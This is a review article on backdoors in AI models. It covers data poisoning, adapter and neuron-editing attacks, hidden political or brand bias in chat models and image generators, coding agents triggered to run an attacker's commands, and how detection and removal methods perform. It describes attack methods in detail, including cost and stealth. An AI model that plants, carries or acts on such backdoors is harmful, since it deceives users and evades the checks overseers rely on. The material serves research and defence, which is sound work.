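# Backdoors planted when AI models are fine-tuned or revised: hidden bias, transfer between text and images, and detection

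## What a backdoor is and how revising a model lets one in

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in an AI model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen cue. The cue is called the trigger, and the planted behaviour is called the target behaviour. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In early research on image classifiers, a small patch in a picture made the model misclassify it. Researchers have since planted backdoors in language models, image generators and agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software.

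Many organisations that use a large model did not build it. They revise a finished one, or download a copy that someone else has revised. A revision is any change to the trained model: training it further on new examples, adding a small file of weights, editing it directly, merging it with another model, compressing it to fit cheaper hardware, or removing a concept that the owner does not want it to draw. Each gives someone a chance to add a behaviour that the owner never asked for. This raises three separate questions: whether such a behaviour can slant what a model writes or draws without anyone noticing, whether it carries between text and images, and why it is hard to find.

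### An invented example

A language model consists of weights and code. The weights are billions of numbers, in many models, arranged in tables that hold what the model has learned. The code uses the weights to compute an answer to a prompt. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to make the desired tokens more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

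Suppose a travel firm fine-tunes a model on 10,000 customer questions paired with answers. A contractor who helped collect the pairs has altered 100 of them. Each altered question contains the word "lantern", and each altered answer recommends a hotel chain called Norvale. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has planted or altered, is 1%.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on poisoned data as finding the weights θ that minimise the sum of −log p(y | x, θ) over all pairs of a question x and an answer y, clean and poisoned together. The contractor's 100 poisoned pairs count in that sum in the same way as the rest. Norvale appears in the answers only where "lantern" appears in the questions, so by finding the weights that best fit all 10,000 pairs, the firm itself trains the model to recommend Norvale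 after "lantern" and to give ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

To see how well the backdoor works, a tester puts "lantern" into 200 new questions and counts the answers that recommend Norvale. If 180 do, the attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, is 90%. The tester also counts how often Norvale turns up in answers to questions without the word, which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) call the false-trigger rate in *Kerkoporta*. If it turns up in 2 of 1,000, such questions rarely reveal the backdoor. If Norvale were a real hotel chain, the tester would also need a count from the model before fine-tuning, because that model might already have recommended the chain sometimes.

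Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. Iwahana and colleagues studied backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. They counted a success whenever the triggered model did not refuse a harmful request, and they identified refusals by keyword search. Syros and colleagues used a much narrower definition, counting a success only when the model produced a specific command in a form that the surrounding software would accept.

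The travel firm might well avoid adjusting all the weights, because that takes a lot of memory. The usual shortcut is to freeze the original weights and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which is a small set of additional weights. If a layer holds a 4,096 by 4,096 table W, with nearly 17 million numbers, the adapter might add two thin tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). The revised layer uses W + BA in place of W, so training sets only about 65,000 numbers. The owner can save these as a separate file and share it with anyone who has the same base model. The file contains whatever the model learned from the training data, including any backdoor.

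"Lantern" is a token trigger, a particular string. Iwahana and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by a style of writing, such as Shakespearean English, or by a sentence structure. A topic trigger is broader still and covers any input about a certain subject, however the user words it. Ordinary users can therefore set off the backdoor for the attacker just by asking about that subject.

### Three things a backdoor is not

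An ordinary bias needs no trigger. A model that favours one hotel chain shows that bias to everyone who asks about hotels, and a tester who asks enough questions about hotels will find it. Banerjee, in a post for the compute policy team of the think tank IAPS, lists systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and "secret loyalties" as separate kinds of model subversion, some active only under certain conditions and others in every context. But biases and backdoors can overlap. A model that disparages one company whenever it comes up and treats all others fairly has both a bias and a topic trigger. A bias is the target behaviour of a backdoor if somebody planted it to appear only under a certain condition.

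An adversarial input works on an unaltered model. The attacker computes a faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel a photograph, or hides an instruction in a web page that an agent will read (prompt injection). Because the attack is entirely in the input, a defender who controls the input can try to filter it, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras*. With a backdoor, the unwanted behaviour is in the model's weights. The input that triggers it can be harmless text with no instruction in it, which a filter that looks for instructions would not detect.

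Malicious code in a model file is an older and better understood threat than tampered weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with code, where loading the file can run the attacker's program, from tampering with weights, where the model has learned a conditional rule. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against malicious code, but they do little against poisoned weights, which are numbers like any others. The damage from malicious code can be just as serious. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) presents an attack written wholly into a model's code that picks out secrets from the user's private training data during fine-tuning. "Backdoor" in that title refers to software, and the attack needs no prepared weights.

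### Who could plant one

The contractor in the example had the weakest position, because someone who contributes training data can add or alter examples but does not see the weights, choose the training method or decide which examples the owner keeps. Such a contributor need not deal with the owner at all. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned samples placed in openly released datasets or scattered across websites from which developers later collect training data. However, the owner holds the data and can inspect it.

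A supplier of a finished checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) or of an adapter has much more control. Syros and colleagues assume that the supplier chooses the data, training method, trigger and target behaviour, but loses all control after publication. The supplier cannot choose the victim or the software the victim uses to run the model, so the backdoor has to work in settings the supplier never sees. The recipient gets the weights without the training data. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, observe that people often adopt fine-tuned weights after checking little more than their leaderboard position, and a backdoored model can rank well because it performs well on the benchmark tasks.

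Insiders with write access can change the weights after training and before deployment. They do not need to poison any data, so an audit of the training set would not detect the change. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), an outsider can get the same access through a stolen account or a build pipeline, the automated system that prepares a model for release.

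A model's builder has every kind of access and also writes the documentation that others rely on. Builders sometimes plant triggers for innocent reasons, such as a fingerprint for recognising stolen copies. A malicious builder would be the hardest case for an auditor. An auditor who suspects a supplier or an insider can compare the model's weights with the original release, but if the builder planted the backdoor before release, there is no clean original to compare them with.

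### Two demonstrations from November 2026

Microsoft published work on two of these routes within three days. Both pieces concerned agents, where the target behaviour is running a command on the user's machine.

The first route is post-training, the stages of training that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant or agent. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that paper, reports experiments on the checkpoint route with two small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. In these experiments the trigger reached the agent in the results of its own tool use, for example in a file it opened, so the user never had to type it. When the trigger appeared, the model issued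 a well-formed command, and the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer, executed it like any other.

Syros and colleagues tested backdoors in three harnesses, with attacks on the secrecy of the user's data, the integrity of that data, and the availability of the machine. In the best configuration, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off, but a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward on the model's own attempts) restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the backdoored models scored higher on standard benchmarks than the clean model they came from, so a user choosing by benchmark would have picked a compromised model. Syros and colleagues conclude that an agent takes more work to backdoor than a chat model,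 though they expect it to get easier.

*Lazare, veni foras* describes a backdoor planted by editing a model's neurons directly, without poisoned training data. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, small units that respond to some inputs and influence the next token. Some are dormant, meaning that suppressing them hardly changes the model's answers. Zeng and colleagues changed only a few dormant neurons in the last layer, making them respond to a trigger, with roughly one neuron for each token of the attacker's command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had found the underlying idea on its own in February 2026.

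Editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer was enough to plant the backdoor in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for terminal work. The edited model produced the command in at least 98.8% of recorded test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the sessions without it. In two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, the rate ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the set-up. The Hacker News, citing the paper, cautions that these figures measure how often the model writes out a short, harmless test command, and that an attack has to get further than that to do damage. The edit also lowered Qwen's pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, from 46.59% to 42.05%, though someone who had only the edited copy would have no reason to find the lower score suspicious.

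Zeng and colleagues also had AI agents build a detector. Without access to the original weights, it flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand on a public hub carried such an edit, the detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each edited checkpoint it caught. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified model (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique.

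Both demonstrations show that this access is enough to plant a backdoor. They provide less evidence about hidden bias. A tester can check a log for an exact command, but has no equally exact check for a slanted paragraph or a logo on a cup in the background of an image.

### How models that handle images are put together

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, describe its three parts using the example of a photograph of cats and the question "What are those?" An encoder turns patches of the photograph into vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image and word vectors as one sequence and answers "two cats". Both kinds of vector lie in the same space, called the shared embedding space, where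 the language model treats them alike.

People who fine-tune such a model often leave the encoder frozen and train the smaller parts that connect it to language. In LLaVA-1.6, a widely used open model, the encoder has about 428 million weights and the connecting layers about 70 million. Wang and colleagues infer that planting a backdoor in text takes fewer resources than planting one in images.

A text-to-image generator works in the other direction, turning a written prompt into a picture. In the common design, called a diffusion model, a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. A second network starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, using the vectors to guide each step, until a picture remains. An attacker can therefore tamper with either the text encoder or the second network. LoRA adapters are a popular way to add a new style or character to these generators, and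 hobbyists exchange them freely.

A unified model produces both text and images. Braun and colleagues tested two, Liquid and JanusPro, that represent a picture as a sequence of tokens from the same vocabulary as words. These models generate one token at a time, each with a probability p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) that depends on all the tokens before it. When a model draws a picture and then writes a caption, the caption therefore depends on the picture's tokens.

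### Three meanings of "carrying across modalities"

A modality is a medium that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or sound. Researchers use "transfer between modalities" to describe three different events, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In **trigger transfer**, a trigger planted in one input medium works in another. Wang and colleagues use a vision-language model with a backdoor that is triggered by a word. Without changing the model or the text prompt, they alter the image so that its vectors have the same effect as the missing word. The attack requires knowledge of the model's weights and the original trigger, which limits who could carry it out.

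In **output transfer**, one trigger changes what a model produces in two media. For example, a user asks a unified model for a picture, and the request contains an innocent-looking word that makes the model add a brand's logo to the picture and praise the brand in the accompanying text. According to Braun and colleagues, this happens because the model generates the picture first, and the logo in it then triggers the praise. They argue that the matching picture and text make the message more believable than either would alone.

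In **preference transfer**, a preference that a model acquired through text shows up in the images it draws. This research grew out of work on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through training data that does not mention it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the idea across media. Preference transfer does not require a trigger, and without one the result is a bias rather than a backdoor in the strict sense. Like a backdoor, it is hard for an owner to find by inspecting the training data, because the examples that carry the preference look clean.

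## Experiments that plant a hidden bias in text models

Early backdoors in language models produced plain errors. A classifier would label any hostile text containing the trigger "positive", and anyone who read the text could see the mistake. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, pointed out that a summary or translation has many acceptable versions, some more favourable to their subject than others, so a backdoor can make a model produce a version that is slanted but still acceptable. A summariser with their backdoor works normally on most news articles but writes favourable summaries of any article that names a chosen person or company. Across several tasks, the backdoored models largely kept their accuracy while scoring 20–30% higher on the attacker's objective. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual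 Prompt Injection*, extended the idea to chat models. A model with their backdoor behaves as if every question on a certain topic came with an unseen instruction.

### An instruction that nobody typed

The backdoored model answers questions on the chosen topic as if an unseen instruction followed each one, and answers all other questions as usual. Yan and colleagues had a stronger model answer questions with the instruction attached. They then deleted the instruction, so the training data never contain it, and kept each question with its slanted answer. A model trained on these pairs learns the slant as its normal way of discussing the topic.

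Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca 7B, an early chat model with 52,000 training examples. Poisoning 520 of these (1%) raised the share of answers that ChatGPT rated negative from 0% to 44.5% for questions about Joe Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, and from 10% to 32% for abortion. Poisoning just 26 examples raised the Biden figure to 26%. Answers on comparable topics hardly changed. Yan and colleagues suspect that answers about abortion changed least because the model's earlier training data already covered it so heavily, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject.

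Putting the instruction in the unaltered model's prompt had a weaker effect, with 11% negative answers about Biden. Small models follow such instructions poorly, and training on examples avoids this problem. The effect of poisoning levelled off at a poisoning rate of about 1%, probably because some questions leave no room for a slant. For example, a model asked whom Biden served as vice president can hardly answer negatively without ignoring the question.

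The slant lowered the quality of the backdoored model's answers about Biden, which GPT-4 rated 5.3 out of 10, against 7.3 for the clean model's. Ratings for general questions stayed about the same. The poisoned training examples were also low in quality, which helped to identify them. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training pair and removed the poor ones, after which negative answers about Biden and OpenAI fell to roughly the clean model's level. The filter worked less well for abortion. Adding a sentence to each prompt asking the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the slant.

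### A larger test on one model

Yan's attacker could contribute only a small part of the training data. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) considered a malicious builder who can poison any amount of the data and then publish the model for others to download. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat, using Yan's three topics and poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, scored how negative each answer was, and they converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. An average of 0.45 on this scale measures how negative the answers are, so it is not comparable with Yan's 44.5%, which is a share of answers.

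Das and colleagues compared five ways of planting the bias. Three used topic triggers: Virtual Prompt Injection, plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, and preference training, in which the model learns to prefer a slanted answer over its original one. The other two used token triggers. The Composite Backdoor Attack activates only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the same prompt, and EmbedX works through the vectors the model uses to represent words. The table gives their results for negative bias, averaged over all topics and poisoning rates. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. CROW and CleanGen are two methods of removing backdoors.

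| Backdoor | Trigger | Negativity | MMLU | Negativity after CROW | MMLU after CROW | Negativity after CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.13 | 0.46 | – | – | – |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | topic | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Plain fine-tuning | topic | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Preference training | topic | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | token | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
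| EmbedX | token | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

In a second version of the training data, each target answer combined an ordinary answer with the slanted one. With this data, Virtual Prompt Injection averaged 0.48, and the other four methods scored the same or slightly lower.

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than token triggers at producing negative bias, but the methods they compared also differed in which model wrote the training data. GPT-4 wrote the slanted answers for Virtual Prompt Injection, while Llama-2, a weaker model, wrote them for the other four methods. Plain fine-tuning, which used a topic trigger and Llama-2's answers, did no better than the two token triggers. Much of the apparent advantage of topic triggers may therefore come from better-written training data, which Das and colleagues also credit for the strong results of Virtual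 Prompt Injection.

The averages also hide large differences between poisoning rates. Virtual Prompt Injection scored about the same on Biden at a rate of 5% (0.45) as at 100% (0.44). Plain fine-tuning stayed close to the unaltered model's score until every example was poisoned, then jumped to 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI. That method would therefore have worked for a builder but not for an outside contributor with a small share of the data.

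MMLU scores fell by only two or three points out of a hundred for most of the backdoors, and not at all for Virtual Prompt Injection. The exception was preference training, which produced the highest negativity score before any attempt at removal (0.61 for Biden), but that model scored 0.21 on MMLU. Guessing on the four-option questions would give about 0.25, so anyone who ran the benchmark would have rejected the model.

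Das and colleagues did not measure how negative the models became on other subjects, or on the same subject without the trigger words. This matters most at a poisoning rate of 100%, where the training data includes no ordinary examples from which the model could learn when not to be negative. MMLU would not reveal a general change of tone, because its questions are multiple choice. Yan and colleagues did check other topics, so their experiment is better evidence that a bias can stay hidden until the targeted subject comes up.

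### Why praise was harder to plant than criticism

Positive backdoors barely changed the score. The unaltered model averaged 0.13, and the best result for any positive backdoor was 0.10. Preference training sometimes made the answers more negative. Das and colleagues argue that the positive backdoors failed because Llama-2 was already polite about all three topics, which left little room for improvement, and because favourable answers were harder for the model to learn.

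As evidence for the second reason, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. An answer's perplexity is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives its tokens. The favourable training answers about Biden had a perplexity of 7.24, compared with 5.39 for the hostile ones, and the other two topics showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Training therefore had to change the model more to make it produce the favourable answers than the hostile ones.

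The judge's scoring scale probably contributed too. It ran from no negativity to extreme negativity, so neutral and gushing answers would both score near the bottom, and an attack that turned balanced answers into advertisements could have gone almost unnoticed. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and saw clear increases where there was room for them. Compared with the clean model, the backdoor raised the share of positive answers from 35.5% to 73% for abortion and from 82.5% to 93% for Biden. These results support the first of the two reasons and give little support to the idea that praise is inherently hard to plant.

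### What removing the bias cost

CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that a trigger causes abrupt jumps. It brought models altered by plain fine-tuning or the Composite Backdoor Attack close to the unaltered model's level of negativity. It failed against Virtual Prompt Injection, where negativity still averaged 0.39, or 0.44 with the joined answers. The bias got worse in some of these models, including one trained to disparage Biden, which went from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW also lowered general ability in all five cases, and an owner who did not know the topic could not easily tell whether it had reduced the bias.

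CleanGen leaves the weights unchanged and runs a second, clean model alongside the suspect one, comparing the probability each assigns to the next token. Where the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen uses the clean model's token instead. This brought all five backdoors down to 0.13 or 0.14 and left MMLU scores intact, but it requires keeping two models in memory. The test favoured CleanGen because its clean model was the exact model from which the backdoored ones had been made. Users have no such model if the builder planted the bias before release.

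Llama-2 dates from 2023. Das and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the tests on its 13-billion-parameter version. They expect other model designs to behave in much the same way but have not tested this. Their judge is itself a language model with its own biases, and they suggest checking its scores against human ratings.

### Letting an agent do the work

To plant a bias, a person used to have to think of a trigger and write the training examples. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates both steps with an AI agent. Given a topic and a target behaviour, the agent proposes a natural-sounding trigger phrase, writes question-and-answer pairs, revises or discards the clumsy ones, and starts the fine-tuning. One run took about 21 minutes and cost well under a dollar.

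In Li and colleagues' main test of bias, a question about fast food was meant to make the model recommend McDonald's. With 200 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, the attack success rate was 94–96% on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. It was 99.85% on GPT-4o, which they poisoned by uploading the data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A version with a political bias reached 98.66%. These successful attacks planted a favourable bias of a kind that Das and colleagues' scale could easily have missed.

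Some of the measured success may not come from the backdoor. McDonald's is an obvious answer to a question about fast food, and the main results don't include how often the unaltered models gave it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, five different attacks with ten poisoned examples each all scored between 30% and 37%, and such similar scores could mean that the model would often have named McDonald's anyway. The rise to more than 90% with more poisoned examples is too large to explain this way, but the results with few poisoned examples are hard to interpret.

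The agent did less well with a longer task. Li and colleagues tried to make a model recommend acceptance of any scientific paper that contained a trigger passage. The success rate reached only 56% even when half the training examples were poisoned, and the attack hardly worked unless the model had first learned to write ordinary reviews. They suspect that a short trigger loses its influence in a text as long as a paper.

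Li and colleagues also tried CROW and CleanGen, and got much worse results than Das and colleagues. The agent's backdoor still produced the recommendation 75.5% of the time after CleanGen and 89.8% after CROW. In the same test, Virtual Prompt Injection still worked 71.4% of the time after CleanGen, so the agent's trigger phrase cannot be the whole explanation. CleanGen may have done poorly because it replaces a token only if the clean model finds that token much less likely, and a clean model that also tends to name McDonald's when asked about fast food would give it little to replace. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the triggers and target answers resemble ordinary text too closely to stand out. CleanGen's success with disparaging answers about Biden therefore doesn't guarantee that it can remove a product recommendation.

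### Triggers in tone and voice

Two experiments from 2026 used triggers that depend on the person asking rather than the topic. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used the emotional tone of the user's message. They described tone on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to agitated, and reworded a small share of the training instructions to match one combination, such as unpleasant and agitated. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 98.25% on their main models. Controls, including one that reworded the emotional messages back to neutral, indicated that no single word or other surface feature fully accounted for the effect. A frustrated user could set off such a backdoor without typing any particular phrase.

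The target behaviour in that experiment was a fixed reply or a class label. A fixed reply is easier to learn than a slant, which has to fit each new question, so the high success rate does not apply to biased prose.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech models, some of which only transcribe speech. The trigger was one person's natural voice, in most experiments that of the actor Judi Dench. Two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech, were enough to plant the backdoor. In the simplest version, the model replaced whatever that person said with a fixed phrase. This worked on 97.0% of new recordings with the transcription model Parakeet and 90.2% with another, Whisper-medium, though the Whisper figure varied considerably between training runs. Other speakers almost never triggered the backdoor.

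Another version, closer to hidden bias, made the model reverse the speaker's meaning by adding or removing a "not" while keeping most of the speaker's words. The transcript would read fluently but attribute the opposite view to the speaker, with no sign in the text that the voice had triggered the change. Further fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor.

### Poisoned data that looks harmless

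Yan and colleagues' filter worked because a slanted answer often fits its question badly. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which the answers are much harder to fault. The examples asked for the name of a bird, and the answers were obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. After training on them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on a 19th-century persona in other conversations too. The old names are odd but harmless, so a reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would have little reason to expect this result.

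To make the persona depend on a trigger, Clarke and colleagues placed a particular user name before each request. When they trained models on 600 of these examples alone, at most 10% of answers to that user showed the persona. They created the backdoor by adding 20,000 clean examples, in which other users asked for birds and got names still in use. The persona then appeared in 71.9% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the trigger name and 77.3% of Gemma-3-4b's, but rarely in answers to other names.

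Their explanation is that the 600 examples always combine the task (naming a bird) with the trigger (the user's name). The model therefore cannot tell which of the two calls for the old-fashioned behaviour, and it tends to connect the behaviour with the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, so only the name is left to account for it. Clarke and colleagues put this into a formula for L, the share of the behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger in ordinary conversation:

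L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

In this formula, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c stand for the model's resistance to connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 0.03.

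Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without any clean data. Their experiments used small language models and a lenient judge to identify the persona. The experiment still shows that an owner who checked a contributor's batch for harm by training a test model on it alone might find almost nothing, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data. Betley and colleagues had earlier found a related effect of clean data. Ninety poisoned examples gave a model a persona whether or not the trigger was present, and adding 3,000 benign examples confined the persona to prompts with the trigger.

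### Loyalty to a company or a person

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an objective in a model that favours a specific actor and becomes active only under a private condition. In the paper's experiments, the loyalty took the form of unsafe help when a conversation met the condition. In a manual count of 20 cases for each model, the trained models showed this behaviour 40% to 70% of the time.

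These numbers are weak evidence that the training worked. A count of 8 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%. Models without the training also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts. The smallest of these, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so 70% of the time, more often than the trained model of the same size.

A model can also favour a company without a planted trigger. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether released models respond more favourably to news about their own makers than to news about other companies. A score of 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies, and −1 would mean the reverse. Models from xAI scored 0.15. The score cannot show whether such partiality is deliberate or comes from ordinary choices about training data.

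### Whether readers notice or change their minds

Researchers who plant a bias themselves know the trigger and can compare the altered model with the clean one, so they can attribute a change in the answers to the poisoned examples. They therefore have strong evidence, at least for small models, that a small amount of data can slant a model's answers on one topic. These experiments do not measure how often anyone plants such a bias outside a laboratory or how the slanted answers affect the people who read them.

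Yan and colleagues read some of their model's answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources, because the text was convincing whether or not it was true. They knew which model had written the answers and what it had learned to do, so ordinary users might well notice less. But GPT-4 rated those answers two points lower for quality, and some users might notice that they were poor without recognising the bias.

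Yan and colleagues and Das and colleagues both used other models to score the text. Human ratings, which Das and colleagues recommend, would show whether people perceive the same slant as those models. To test whether the slant changes opinions, an experimenter would have to randomly assign readers to slanted or clean answers and compare their views afterwards. The result would probably depend on the subject. People with settled views on abortion may dismiss an answer they dislike, while someone with no preference about where to eat may go to the place the model names.

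## Experiments that plant a hidden bias in image generators

A picture has to include details that a written answer could leave out. If a user asks for a doctor reading a chart, the picture has to show a doctor of a particular age, sex and skin colour, in particular clothes and a particular room, even if the prompt specifies none of these. *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this freedom. The backdoored generator produces a picture that still matches the prompt but also contains a feature the attacker chose, such as a brand of shirt. Anyone who checks only whether the picture matches the prompt will accept it.

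### Early attacks on generators

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, planted some of the first backdoors in image generators by altering only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an open model. They left the network that draws the picture unchanged. They started with two identical copies of the encoder, kept one (E) fixed and trained the other (Ẽ). For an ordinary prompt w, training kept Ẽ(w) close to E(w), so the pictures hardly changed. For a prompt containing the trigger, training moved the output of Ẽ towards E(y), the vectors for a description y that the attacker had written. The drawing network then drew y as if the user had typed it. Planting one such backdoor took less than two minutes.

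In one example, the trigger was a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter. When a prompt for boats on a lake contained it, the model produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley instead, which any user would notice. A second version came closer to a hidden bias, because it followed the user's prompt except for one attribute, such as the style. But people writing in English don't type Cyrillic letters, so the attacker would also need a way to get the trigger into their prompts.

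BadT2I, which Zhai and colleagues published in 2023, planted backdoors by training the model on poisoned pairs of text and images. It could change a patch of pixels, an object or the style of the whole picture. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues point out in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (2024) that BadT2I needed hundreds of pairs and a long training run. It also gave the attacker only coarse control, because it could make the model generate a category such as "person" but not a particular politician.

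### Two ordinary words as the trigger

Naseh and colleagues triggered each backdoor with a pair of common words that a user might well type together. When a prompt contained both "doctor" and "reading", one backdoor made the doctor dark-skinned. Another responded to "president" and "writing" by giving the president a bald head and a red tie. Users would set off these backdoors by accident, so the attacker would not need to alter their prompts.

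To make the poisoned pairs, the researchers had Midjourney, a commercial image generator, draw pictures from descriptions that named the bias, then deleted the bias from the descriptions. For example, a picture of a president in a red tie had a caption that mentioned the president but not the tie. As with Yan and colleagues' text data, the model learns the unmentioned feature as part of the subject's normal appearance. The training set also contained clean pictures for each trigger word on its own, which taught the model to show the bias only when both words appeared. Adding more of these pictures reduced the bias in prompts that contained only one trigger word.

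The experiments covered hundreds of fine-tuned models and more than 200,000 generated pictures. LLaVA, a vision-language model, classified each picture using a yes-or-no question, such as whether it showed a top hat. On a sample of 500 pictures, LLaVA's labels matched people's 97.6% of the time for skin colour and 90.4% for the hat, so the counts are fairly reliable.

In the easiest test, which repeated a single prompt 1,000 times, about 93% of the pictures showed the planted feature on average. A harder test used 300 prompts of varying length for each backdoor, with 20 pictures per prompt. The highest rate in this test was 80.8%, for dark-skinned doctors in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 18.2% for the unaltered model. The table gives the results of poisoning Stable Diffusion 3, a later generator with a different design.

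| Trigger words | Planted feature | Unaltered model | Backdoored model | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 2% | 65% | 63 |
| professor, cinematic | female | 7% | 62% | 55 |
| president, writing | bald, red tie | 3% | 52% | 49 |
| doctor, reading | dark skin | 27% | 49% | 22 |
| Chinese, eating | old | 42% | 62% | 20 |

The backdoored models drew old people and female professors equally often, but the backdoor accounted for far more of the female professors. Before it was backdoored, Stable Diffusion 3 drew old people in 42% of the pictures for prompts containing "Chinese" and "eating". Someone who noticed the bias afterwards would have trouble telling how much of it an attacker had planted.

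These models learned from 400 poisoned pictures and 400 clean ones for each of the two words, so a third of the data was poisoned. Someone who uploads pictures to the web in the hope that a developer will collect them could never reach that share. Naseh and colleagues therefore mixed the same pictures into sets of 10,000 to 200,000 others. In the largest set, only 0.2% of the data was poisoned, but the bias rate was still well above the unaltered model's, probably because very few of the other captions contained both trigger words and the model saw few clean examples to counter the poisoned ones. Such captions are rare even in huge collections. In a filtered part of LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, Naseh and colleagues found 88 captions with both "Einstein" and "writing", and none of the pictures showed a top hat.

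A separate test varied the number of poisoned pictures from 50 to 1,600. Using more poisoned pictures raised the bias rate for prompts with both trigger words and, more slowly, for prompts with only one, so an attacker who wants a stronger effect has to accept more unintended activations.

The 400 pictures cost $10 to $15, because Midjourney charged two to three cents per request and about a fifth of the results were unusable. Having GPT-4 write the descriptions added less than a dollar. The estimate leaves out the cost of fine-tuning, which the victim pays if the attacker only contributes data.

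### How well the two-word backdoor hid

Builders of image datasets often use CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to discard mismatched pairs. About 78% of the pairs that Naseh and colleagues generated passed the usual threshold, and an attacker can throw the others away before releasing the data. The finished generator passed the same kind of check. For prompts with both "doctor" and "reading", the backdoored version of Stable Diffusion 2 scored 20.1 for fit and the unaltered version 20.2. The slant in Yan's experiment, by contrast, had lowered the quality of the answers.

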